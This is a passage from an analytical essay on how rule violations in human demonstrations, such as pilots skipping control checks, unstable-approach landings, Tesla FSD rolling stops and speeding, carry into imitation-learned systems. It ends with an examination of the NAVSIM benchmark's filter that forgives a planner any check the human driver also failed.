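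$$P(X\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{14}\frac{\binom{18}{k}\binom{157}{14-k}}{\binom{175}{14}}\approx 5\times 10^{-6}$$

Each term is the number of ways to fill the first 14 takeoffs with $k$ of the 18 checked takeoffs and the rest unchecked, divided by the number of ways to choose 14 takeoffs from 175. The result is about 1 in 200,000.

That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the cutoff at 14 comes from looking at the data. The fourteenth takeoff has a check, and stopping there makes the cluster look as dense as possible. Eighteen windows start at the first takeoff and end on a check, and multiplying by 18 to allow for that choice raises the chance to at most 1 in 11,000. Another test uses the average position of the checks, so it doesn't require choosing a window. If the checks were spread at random, the average should be near 88, the middle of the record, but it is about 51. A shuffled record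 would have an average that early roughly once in 2,000 tries.

Both calculations treat each takeoff as a separate decision, which is doubtful. The crew flew four legs on 20 May 2014, for example. If the first four takeoffs in the record were also on a single day, the four checks may only show that the crew was careful that day. Both figures therefore overstate the evidence against a constant rate, but a decline early in the record still seems likely.

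The record also shows a burst of checks followed by a low, roughly level rate, rather than a steady decline. After takeoff 14, the crew made ten checks in 161 takeoffs, about one in 16, and the spacing of those ten is well within what chance would produce.

Training may explain the burst. Both pilots took their recurrent courses between the start of the record and 20 September 2013. The published list has no dates, but at the record's average pace, the fourteenth takeoff would fall at about the same time. The pilots may have been practicing for the course, or still remembering it for a few days afterwards, before returning to their usual habit. In that case, the first 14 takeoffs briefly interrupted an old habit, and the drift happened before the recording began. The contract pilot's memory of complete checks years earlier also fits this explanation.

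Data from a single crew, with an arbitrary starting date, can't answer the question. A better test would use dated flights from several crews, starting before the habit formed, with training dates and changes of procedure marked. At Bedford the overall rate of violations is more informative than the trend, because forgetting could not plausibly produce a rate of 99%. The trend could matter a great deal for a violation that occurs on one flight in six.

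### How common skipped checks are

The NTSB found no data on how often other business-jet crews skipped the control check, and suggested that this crew might not be unusual. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check on 15.62% of flights and no valid check on 2.03%, so they did not complete the full check on 17.66%.

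The Bedford crew made no control check on 90% of their flights, so they were unusual, at least in how often they skipped it. But the comparison probably makes the rest of the industry look more careful than it was. The data came from operators with flight-monitoring programs, which only about 1% of business operators had, and crews who know that someone will review their data have a reason to be careful.

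Some of the partial checks may not have been deliberate violations either. A check counted only if each control surface moved through nearly its full range, so a pilot who pressed the rudder pedals a little short of the stop would be recorded as noncompliant. The NBAA also noticed that manufacturers describe the check differently for different models, and asked them for clearer instructions.

Flights with no valid check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards, which the NBAA thought might be a reaction to the preliminary report. But the rate had been 6.29% in January 2013, the first month of data, when partial checks were at their lowest. The combined rate that month was almost exactly the three-year average. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect flights moving from one category to the other, perhaps because the mix of aircraft changed. By December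 2015, the rate of flights with no valid check was back up to 2.03%. Overall noncompliance barely changed after the NTSB's final report. It was 17.66% in the period before the report and 17.58% in the three months after.

The NBAA blamed the skipped checks on complacency and a lack of professional discipline, but its study measured neither. It used data stripped of identifying details, so nobody could ask a crew what had happened. Rob Mark, a business-jet pilot and journalist, pointed out in *Flying* magazine that operators would not share their data without that anonymity.

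Names are not the only thing missing from the published totals. Werfelman (2016), in *Bad Habits*, has a subtitle saying that nearly one-fifth of business aviation pilots "habitually neglected" the checks. The study found that crews fell short on nearly one-fifth of *flights*, which could happen in very different ways:

- Every crew might fall short on about one flight in six. The average aircraft in the study made 379 flights, so most aircraft with that many flights would have between 52 and 82 noncompliant ones. This would look like ordinary forgetfulness, or like a check that is easy to do incompletely.
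- A little under a fifth of crews might fall short every time, and the rest never. Most aircraft would then have no noncompliant flights, and a minority would have hundreds. This would look like local habits of the Bedford kind.

An arbitrary code for each aircraft would be enough to tell these patterns apart without revealing anyone's identity. A code for each demonstrator would do the same for training data. A dataset that pools demonstrations without recording which ones came from the same person loses much of the evidence about whether a violation was a slip or a habit.

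### Landing from an unstable approach

Airline pilots break a different rule much more consistently. As an airliner descends to land, it should be "stabilized" by a set height, meaning it is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps in position. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, recommended 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines require a crew that misses any of the criteria to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

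*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, compiled figures from around 2011 and earlier. About 3.5 to 4% of approaches were unstable, and crews continued 95 to 97% of those to a landing. At those rates, 10,000 approaches would include 350 to 400 unstable ones and perhaps 10 to 20 go-arounds. Agencies that tracked compliance with go-around policies told the project team off the record that it had stayed at 3 to 5% for a long time.

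The lack of an upward trend in this record doesn't rule out normalized deviance, because the record would also be level if a group had finished drifting from the rule before anyone started counting. Differences between groups are more informative. A couple of airlines reported that their crews went around from nearly 100% of unstable approaches. If that is accurate, an airline can operate under the rule, and the low go-around rate elsewhere reflects local norms more than the demands of flying.

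The Presage Group, a research firm, ran an anonymous online survey to find out what pilots were thinking, and 2,340 pilots completed it. Many had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe either their latest such landing or their latest such go-around, so that the comparison would not simply reflect different kinds of pilot. The ratings below run from 1 to 6.

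| Pilots' answers | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in clear conditions | 73% | 85% |
| Wind shear present | 20% | 13% |
| Wet, icy or otherwise contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt it was the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Felt they should not have made that decision | 1.43 | 4.15 |

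Pilots more often landed when the weather was good and the runway was dry, and they judged those approaches manageable, as people tolerating a risk would. They also tended to say afterwards that they should have decided differently, which suggests a mistake. Fewer than half of those who recalled landing said that their company reprimanded pilots for it, which fits a group that has accepted the practice. Blajev and Curtis favor "normalization of deviance" as the explanation, but the survey contains evidence for all three.

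Some of that evidence is weak. The pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier on average, and knowing how an approach ended can change how dangerous it seems in memory. Pilots answering a safety survey may also express more regret than they felt at the time. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the survey did not measure how dangerous each approach was.

### Whether the rule was too strict

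Blajev and Curtis report that pilots did not consider the criteria realistic. By their own standards, the pilots surveyed would go around if the aircraft was not on the correct path by roughly 800 feet, or if its speed and descent rate were not corrected by about 500 feet. They were considerably stricter when braking conditions were poor. The written guidance was also inconsistent. It allowed a pilot circling to land to level the wings as late as 300 feet, so a pilot on a straight approach might reasonably wonder why being off the path at 400 feet was unsafe.

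Other answers in the survey make this disagreement look smaller. Average agreement with company policy was above the midpoint of the scale in every group, and among the randomly assigned pilots it was nearly the same whether they recalled landing or going around. Disliking the policy therefore does not seem to explain why a pilot broke it on a particular day. The pilots' preferred height for correcting speed and descent rate was also close to the Foundation's existing recommendation for clear weather. Blajev and Curtis suspect that calling the criteria unrealistic is partly a rationalization.

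A better argument for relaxing the rule is that going around has risks too. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. A crew should go around only when landing would be more dangerous, and a single set of criteria for every runway and all weather can't always identify those cases. Blajev and Curtis concluded that the Foundation's existing guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

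They proposed revising the criteria and the height at which they apply, and separating the definition of a stable approach from the decision to go around. They also wanted to give crews some limited discretion. For example, a company might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Crews could extend this to ten seconds on a long, dry runway if all crew members agreed beforehand and the runway had a set margin of extra length. The project's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted any new criteria. In slides for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, Curtis (2017) proposed loosening the rule by changing "shall" to "should" for the elements of a stable approach, but also called for airlines to track compliance and set targets for it.

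Rewriting a limit because nearly everyone exceeds it is uncomfortably close to what NASA did with O-ring erosion. Accident data offer an independent check, and they support the original rule more than the pilots' behavior does. Blajev and Curtis report that just over half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway followed a fully stable approach, and they use this to argue that preventing unstable approaches is not enough. But nearly all landings follow a stable approach. Suppose that 48% of these accidents came from the 3.7% or so of landings that followed an unstable one. The risk per landing would then be

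$$\frac{0.48/0.037}{0.52/0.963}\approx 24$$

times as high after an unstable approach. This is a rough estimate, since the accident counts and the landing rates come from different datasets, and bad weather may cause both the instability and the accident. Still, the criteria seem to pick out approaches that are much more dangerous than average, even though most of them end in a normal landing. The case for changing the rule depends on whether someone can identify the harmless ones in advance.

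The control check at Bedford raises no such difficulty, because it finds a locked control before the airplane moves, and none of the investigators suggested that crews would be safer without it. An earlier NTSB study of accidents between 1978 and 1990 examined ten that happened on takeoff. An omitted or badly performed checklist was a cause of six of them, including one that involved locked controls.

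### What a copy of these pilots would do

A system trained to imitate the flights on the Bedford recorder would make a complete control check about once in every 88 takeoffs. It would also release the gust lock every time, as the pilots had on all 175 flights, so it would probably perform perfectly when tested on similar recordings. The missing check would matter only if something else went wrong, which never happened on the flights in the training data.

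Cloning would work better on the NBAA's pooled flights than on the Bedford recordings. Crews in the NBAA sample made the full check 82% of the time, so a system that always took the most common action would always make it. Methods that assume most demonstrations are sound would also work on the NBAA data, but they would treat the two complete checks in the Bedford recordings as anomalies.

If the written rule is right, a system trained on unstable approaches would learn the wrong behavior even from a worldwide sample. Pilots usually land, so a system that always copied the most common action would never go around. A more detailed model that included wind and runway conditions might learn that pilots are more cautious in bad conditions, but it would have only 10 or 20 go-arounds to learn from in every 10,000 approaches. Constraint inference would probably not identify the stability criteria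 as a limit at all, since the experts usually land without meeting them.

For the control check, it is reasonable to override the recordings with the written rule, because the rule is sound and following it takes little effort. If the system also followed the written rule on unstable approaches, and flew as many of them as people do, it would go around from them 20 to 33 times as often, and each go-around has its own risks. To do better than either the pilots or the rule, engineers would need to estimate the dangers of landing and of going around for a given runway, wind and degree of instability. That requires accident and incident data matched to recorded approaches, including the many that ended safely.

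## Rolling stops and speeding in Tesla's driving software

Tesla trains its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on recordings of its customers, who roll through stop signs and break speed limits like other drivers. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla's engineers designed FSD's first rolling stops, so the software did not learn them from recordings.

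### A rolling stop by design

On 20 October 2020 Tesla gave a limited group of users a version of FSD that could roll through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver faces a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

- The feature was switched on in the car's FSD settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
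- It was traveling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was good enough on the approach.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The conditions for tolerating this risk were written down, which is never the case in recordings of human drivers. They also prohibited rolling through a stop in front of any car the software had detected, which a limit on the average number of missed stops would allow.

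The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop feature. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with it. Tesla wrote in a notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that it had issued the recall "proactively", but the dates suggest that NHTSA's objections prompted it.

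Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because the defect was the rolling-stop feature working as intended. According to the filing, entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of collision.

The lack of crashes is weak evidence that the feature was safe, because the filing does not give the number of rolling stops. If cars make $N$ independent rolling stops without a crash, the true crash rate per stop could still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. Even 100,000 rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash per 33,000 stops.

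The safeguards also depended on the car's own detection. If the software missed a cyclist, it would wrongly treat the conditions for rolling as met. A full stop gives the software and the driver more time to notice the cyclist, much as a control check gives pilots a chance to discover a locked control. People who roll through stop signs also miss cyclists, but different drivers miss different ones, while a gap in the software's detection would be the same in every car with the feature on.

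### Learning from people who roll

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD, which Tesla had not yet released. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had almost none. A neural network trained on video from Tesla cars had replaced that code, and there was no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection, the car slowed for the stop sign but crossed the painted line and continued without stopping.

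Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analyzed. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* adds that Musk had first put the figure at 5%. Both figures come from Tesla, and neither account describes the sample or defines a stop.

Roadside observers have found far more full stops. NBC Connecticut recorded full stops 24% of the time, and Massey University recorded them 17% of the time on clear roads and 68% in front of traffic. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because a car's sensors can detect movement at half a mile an hour that an observer would count as a stop.

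The figures may also measure different things. In Notebookcheck's wording, 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs, which would be a share of drivers rather than stops. If every driver stopped fully at 24% of signs, independently each time, about 0.3% ($0.24^4$) would stop fully at four signs in a row, so Tesla's number and Connecticut's could both be right. The share of individual stops matters more for behavior cloning.

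Musk said that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, and that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk on how Tesla selected its training data. By early 2023 Tesla had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. A Tesla engineer named Shroff told Isaacson that the company used data from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, scored the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

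This kind of grading should remove many mistakes, since a grader can see a driver swerve late or miss a sign, but it is less likely to remove habits the graders share. A passenger might well give five stars to a smooth rolling stop on an empty street, so Tesla would need a separate instruction to keep it out of the training data.

The correction also has to be large. Let $f$ be the share of stop-sign clips that show a full stop, and let each of those clips count $w$ times as much as a rolling one. A system that copies the weighted mixture stops fully with probability

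$$\frac{wf}{wf+(1-f)}$$

Reaching 99% would require weighting each full-stop clip about 310 times as heavily as a rolling one if $f$ is 24%, and about 20,000 times as heavily if $f$ is 0.5%. Tesla has not published its clip weights, and the formula leaves out everything else that affects how a network generalizes.

Discarding every rolling clip would be simpler, but it would change the mix of situations. At the rates in Massey's footage, with equal numbers of busy and clear approaches, 80% of the full stops would involve another car. The system would then have relatively few examples of stopping at an empty intersection, where people are most likely to roll.

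Tesla can also hire drivers to provide demonstrations. It reports in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, that trained operators drove nearly two million miles in Europe to collect "Golden Manual" data. An employer can tell these drivers to make full stops and can ask them about any violation, which it can't easily do with customers.

The same dashboard describes the network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans" and lists obeying traffic rules among the results of that training. Tesla tested this on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. The pass rate for stop signs was 92.9% (191 failures in 2,707 attempts), the second lowest of 24 kinds of test, compared with 99.2% for intersections in general.

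Tesla counted a failure when the safety driver intervened, and it does not break the failures down by cause. Some may have been rolling stops, but others could have been missed signs or late braking. The test may also have let some rolls through. The criteria require a legal stop, but a safety driver who considers a slow roll normal might not step in. (The NAVSIM driving benchmark openly waives some penalties when the human driver broke the same rule.)

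### Speeding to match traffic

Tesla has asked European regulators for an exemption that would let FSD drive above the speed limit it detects when surrounding traffic does. According to Claims Journal (2026), Tesla offers two speed settings in Europe. "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset" lets the car exceed the legal limit by a margin the driver chooses. American owners can pick from modes that include "Hurry" and "Mad Max".

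The argument for matching traffic is that a car slower than the traffic around it encourages tailgating and overtaking, and other drivers may not expect it. Tesla's evidence comes from 708 recorded moments in Europe when FSD was driving above the detected speed limit with at least one other vehicle nearby. In the 680 that remained after Tesla excluded slow traffic, FSD was at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles 98% of the time and was never faster than the fastest one.

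This shows that the software was following traffic, but not that following traffic was safer than keeping to the speed limit. Tesla selected moments when other vehicles were present, so the sample leaves out any speeding on empty roads.

Tesla reports that in North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and that people may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. The figures also cover the whole system, with a supervising driver, so they can't isolate the effect of speeding.

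Sweden's transport authority opposed European approval of FSD because of its speeding function. *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (newmobility.news, 2026) quotes a letter in which the authority warned that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". As of June 2026, the authority would vote in favor only if Tesla removed the function. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved FSD because the driver remains ultimately responsible.

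Suppose drivers in Sweden average 58 km/h where the limit is 50, and one car in four drives itself. If the automated cars keep to the limit, the average speed falls to $0.75\times58+0.25\times50=56$ km/h. If they match the human drivers around them, it stays at 58 and Sweden loses that reduction. The reduction could be larger than 2 km/h, because drivers stuck behind an automated car that keeps to the limit have to slow down too. But keeping to the limit also creates an 8 km/h gap between automated cars and human drivers, which is the danger that supporters of matching want to avoid.

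Tesla's data suggests that FSD would not make traffic faster, since it rarely exceeded the median speed. The stronger objection is that it would preserve a group's habit of speeding and give people who now keep to the limit a car that speeds. A driver who speeds on a dry, empty road can decide to slow down outside a playground, whereas an owner who sets a speed offset makes one decision for many roads, unless they keep adjusting it.

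Matching the speed of traffic is probably safer than keeping to the limit on some roads but not on others. Tesla could test this by randomly assigning otherwise identical cars to do one or the other, then comparing collisions on each type of road, including those in which another car hit someone while trying to overtake the test car.

According to Teslarati, a US federal safety agency was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate drivers' habits that don't strictly follow traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. NHTSA has enforced the rules as written.

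### Violations with other or unknown causes

The car in Musk's demonstration probably learned its rolling stop from recordings of human drivers, given what Tesla said about its data. Those recordings do not obviously explain why the car almost ran a red light on the same drive, when Musk had to intervene. Kothari describes the system as confused, and Tesla's critics have long suspected that many of its violations are errors of this kind.

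In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the FSD beta. Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, reports that NHTSA's tests had found cars failing to stop fully at stop signs, going straight from turn-only lanes, entering intersections on yellow lights without enough caution and responding poorly to changes in the speed limit. NHTSA asked for the recall on 25 January, and Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

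Six months later, version 12 was still unreleased, so its end-to-end training can't explain these violations. Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed to Tesla's reliance on cameras, which can miss things. Hand-written driving rules could also have caused them.

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation focused on traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most reports involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

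Some details are evidence against the software having copied a habit from drivers. At least some cars appeared to stop completely at a red light and then drive through it. Several incidents also happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a fix. This clustering resembles the badly placed railway signals in Reason's example. A copied habit would more likely appear at many intersections, although a network could have copied something that drivers do only at that one.

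In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Tesla for the causes. By then, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. None of the 11 requests mentions training data, but for each crash NHTSA wanted to know how the software had classified the signals and signs, whether that classification was correct, and what the software then planned to do. Those answers could narrow down the cause. If the software registered a red light as green, the violation began as a perception error. If it registered red and drove through anyway, the fault lies in how it chose its actions, and the training recordings become a plausible source.

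Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026. Later that year, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility. Electrek reported that the traffic-violation investigation was still open. The cause of a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, is unclear. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on, but that alone does not show why the car failed to stop.

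The most detailed independent evidence of speeding comes from Johanna.be, a road-safety group that tested FSD in 30 km/h zones around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reported in September that FSD had exceeded the limit in most of the zones. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, added in November that FSD averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the zones and displayed the wrong limit in 90%, in some cases switching to 50 moments after correctly reading a sign for 30.

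If both percentages refer to the same zones, FSD displayed the wrong limit while speeding in at least 45% of them, which is at least four-fifths of the zones where it sped. Most of this speeding therefore looks like a mistake about the limit, since 44 km/h would be legal on a 50 km/h street. But in at least 35% of the zones, the display was wrong and the car did not speed, so something besides the displayed limit was affecting its speed. Traffic, street layout or driving habits learned from people could have played a part.

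The group also tested six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. FSD displayed the wrong speed limit on all six and repeatedly tried to overtake. Otherwise, it often yielded to cyclists. A network trained on few examples of cycle streets might treat them as ordinary roads, where overtaking is legal. Training on recordings of Belgian drivers would help only if those drivers obey the rule.

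The University of Queensland (2026) found in a 100-day road test that FSD had trouble with time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. Tesla's European tests had a 99.5% pass rate in school zones, although safety drivers decided when to intervene.

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner supplied three links to video, which may show the cars' speed but can't show the limit the software had registered. As of 13 October, NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Some of the robotaxis carry human safety monitors, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Estonia's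 reason for accepting FSD, that a driver remains responsible, would not apply to it.

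## The NAVSIM driving benchmark: forgiving what the human driver also did

Tesla's graders could watch a clip and decide whether the software should copy the driver, but researchers who compare driving systems on thousands of scenes need a rule that a computer can apply. In NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recordings of human driving, software automatically passes any check that the human driver failed in the same scene. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced this human-reference forgiveness with the benchmark's second version.

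Developers compete on this benchmark. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reported first place on the NAVSIM leaderboard as of April 2026. The Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, has built the same forgiveness into its tool for evaluating planned paths.

### How NAVSIM scores a planned path

A planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car should go. In NAVSIM it receives camera images, the car's speed and recent motion, and a command to go left, straight or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulator drives that path through the recorded scene while the surrounding vehicles react to it, and nine checks grade the result from 0 to 1. The overall score, called EPDMS, multiplies four of the checks by a weighted average of the other five:

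$$\text{EPDMS}=f_{\text{NC}}\,f_{\text{DAC}}\,f_{\text{DDC}}\,f_{\text{TLC}}\times\frac{5f_{\text{TTC}}+5f_{\text{EP}}+2f_{\text{LK}}+2f_{\text{HC}}+2f_{\text{EC}}}{16}$$

The first four metrics cover at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving against traffic (DDC) and running red lights (TLC). A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The other five are time to collision (TTC), progress (EP), lane keeping (LK), comfort given the car's earlier motion (HC), and consistency between one plan and the next (EC).

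*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) introduced the lane-keeping check after finding that NAVSIM's original checks could let unsafe driving through. Its version penalized even momentary departures from the center of the lane. Cao and colleagues relaxed it so that a car fails only if it stays more than half a meter off center for more than two seconds.

Each $f_m$ in the formula is a filtered score:

$$f_m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the human driver scored 0 on check } m\\ \text{the planner's own score on } m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

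Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. The first is that annotations can be wrong. In one scene, a truck hid a traffic signal and the dataset recorded the light as red, so the human driver seemed to run it, but the surrounding video frames showed that it was green. The second is that a maneuver can fail a check and still be justified. In another scene, a driver took a narrow turn past a stationary car and came close enough to fail the time-to-collision check, but the turn was safe and drivers commonly make it.

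The human did nothing wrong in either scene, but the filter treats every human violation that scores zero the same way, because it has no input for the reason behind the violation. It excuses the planner whether the human driver was avoiding an obstacle, looking at a phone, or cutting a corner because everyone in town does. This amounts to assuming that every such violation was either a risk worth taking or a fault in the rule or its measurement, and never a mistake or a bad habit. Cao and colleagues warn that the filter could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety", and call for further work on the trade-off.

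### A parked truck and a distracted driver

Suppose a parked truck blocks the lane, and the human driver passes it by driving in the oncoming lane at 8 meters per second for two and a half seconds. The driving-direction check measures how far a car travels against traffic within any one second. Less than 2 meters scores 1, from 2 up to 6 meters scores 0.5, and 6 meters or more scores 0. This driver covers 8 meters in a second, so he or she scores 0 and also fails lane keeping.

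Another driver might make the same movement on an empty road while distracted by a phone. In both recordings, the human scores zero on the same two checks. The table gives the overall scores for planners that copy the human and planners that stay in their lane. It assumes full marks on every other check, except that a planner stuck behind the truck gets 0.2 for progress.

| Scene | What the planner does | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
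|---|---|---|---|
| Truck blocks the lane | Crosses the line to pass | 0 | 1 |
| Truck blocks the lane | Waits behind the truck | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Empty lane, distracted human | Drifts across the line | 0 | 1 |
| Empty lane, distracted human | Stays in its lane | 1 | 1 |

In the truck case, the filter corrects a real flaw, because without it a planner would score higher by waiting behind the truck indefinitely. But on the empty road, the filter gives drifting into the oncoming lane the same score as driving properly. The collision checks would still penalize a planner that hit an oncoming car, unless the human had failed those checks too.

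The filter also doesn't measure how far the planner goes beyond what the human did. A planner that stayed in the oncoming lane long after passing the truck would still pass on driving direction.

Because the filter applies only when the human scores zero on a check, a planner can lose points for driving more cautiously. If the human had passed the truck at 5 meters per second, the human's direction score would have been 0.5 and the filter would not have applied to that check. A planner that copied this slower pass would score 0.5 overall, half of what it would get for copying the faster one.

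### A violation that no driver committed

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested the benchmark with "Ignore-All", a planner that should do badly because it drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. It scored 79.6 out of 100 on 12,146 test scenes, while a replay of the human drivers' paths scored 74.0.

The cause was a numerical fault. Before simulating a path, NAVSIM estimates the car's speed along it, and with the software versions that Wei and colleagues tested, this estimate could be wildly wrong. In one case it put the starting speed at minus 491 meters per second instead of about 12.5, and the simulated car ended up kilometers off the road. The human's path went through the same calculation, so the human appeared to fail the drivable-area, direction and lane-keeping checks in nearly every scene.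 The filter then turned more than 99.9% of Ignore-All's failures on those three checks into passes.

When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human replay scored 88.9 and Ignore-All scored 13.3. They say the numerical fault started the problem and the filter turned it into credit. With the fault present and the filter off, the human replay, Ignore-All and a standard rule-based planner all scored close to zero, so anyone looking at the results would have noticed something was wrong.

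Wei and colleagues point out that the filter has no independent way to distinguish a shared numerical failure from a legitimate exception. They don't recommend simply removing it, because strict scoring can give even human driving a zero in scenes with many interactions. The zeros in their own runs are weak evidence for this, because the fault affected those runs. They recommend that benchmark users report how often the filter changes a fail to a pass.

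### From scores to training labels

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that measurement for training data in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*. They examined GTRS-Dense, a planner that chooses among 16,384 candidate paths. Its developers ran every candidate through NAVSIM's checks in each of 103,288 recorded scenes and stored the results as training labels. The network learns to predict these results from the car's sensor data, and when driving, the planner picks the candidate with the best predicted results.

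The label generator includes the forgiveness rule. When the human driver scored zero on a check, the generator marks all 16,384 candidates as passing it. The rule can therefore change thousands of labels, whereas during evaluation it changes one planner's score on that check.

Guo and colleagues reran the generator with forgiveness switched off and compared the results with the published labels. With forgiveness on, their setup reproduced the published labels exactly in all but 10 scenes. The human scored zero on at least one check in 12,576 scenes, about one in eight. In 11,237 scenes, or 10.9%, some candidates had failed a check that others passed, and forgiveness changed the labels so that all of them passed, erasing a distinction that training would have used. The table covers the five of the seven training checks that forgiveness affected.

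| Check | Scenes forgiven | Scenes in which no candidate had fully passed | Median number of candidates failing before forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 151 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 1,057 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 386 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 9 | 16,384 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 5 | 16,384 |

Lane keeping accounts for about three-quarters of the cases. In the median forgiven scene, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates (88%) went from fail to pass. These changes are concentrated in a minority of scenes, and forgiveness altered only 1.4% of the labels across all seven checks.

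The counts also suggest that the checks fail for different reasons. In about half of the forgiven traffic-light scenes, every candidate path failed. If no available path could have complied, the human's apparent violation probably came from the annotation or from where the car already was, and forgiving it removed no useful information. In 98% of the forgiven lane-keeping scenes, by contrast, some candidates stayed in the lane when the human did not.

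The reasons those drivers left the center of the lane are less clear. In 32% of the scenes with mixed lane-keeping results, the human never got more than a meter from the centerline. That could be an ordinary habit of positioning, a small correction for a parked car, or a sign that the half-meter limit is too strict. In 9% of the scenes, the human went more than 3.5 meters off, roughly the width of a lane, which looks more like a lane change or a detour. These are guesses from distances alone, but the recordings include camera images, so someone could review a few hundred of these scenes and count how many contain an obstacle, an annotation error or no visible reason.

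Forgiveness passed paths that strayed much farther than the human drivers did. At their farthest, the paths it changed from fail to pass were a median of 6.09 meters from the centerline, compared with 1.43 meters for the humans. Only 9.1% of the changed paths stayed within half a meter of the human's path throughout. However, 65.7% also failed the drivable-area check, whose results forgiveness never changed in this dataset, so the planner can still reject them.

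The fault that Wei and colleagues found doesn't explain these results. Guo and colleagues checked the simulated path of every human driver in the dataset, and none strayed more than 5.53 meters from the recorded one. But they found another numerical problem on a newer type of Intel processor, where the same code failed to reproduce the full set of labels for any of 4,992 scenes because a mathematical library used a different routine. Whether a path passes a check can therefore depend on the computer that runs the check.

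### What the planner failed to learn

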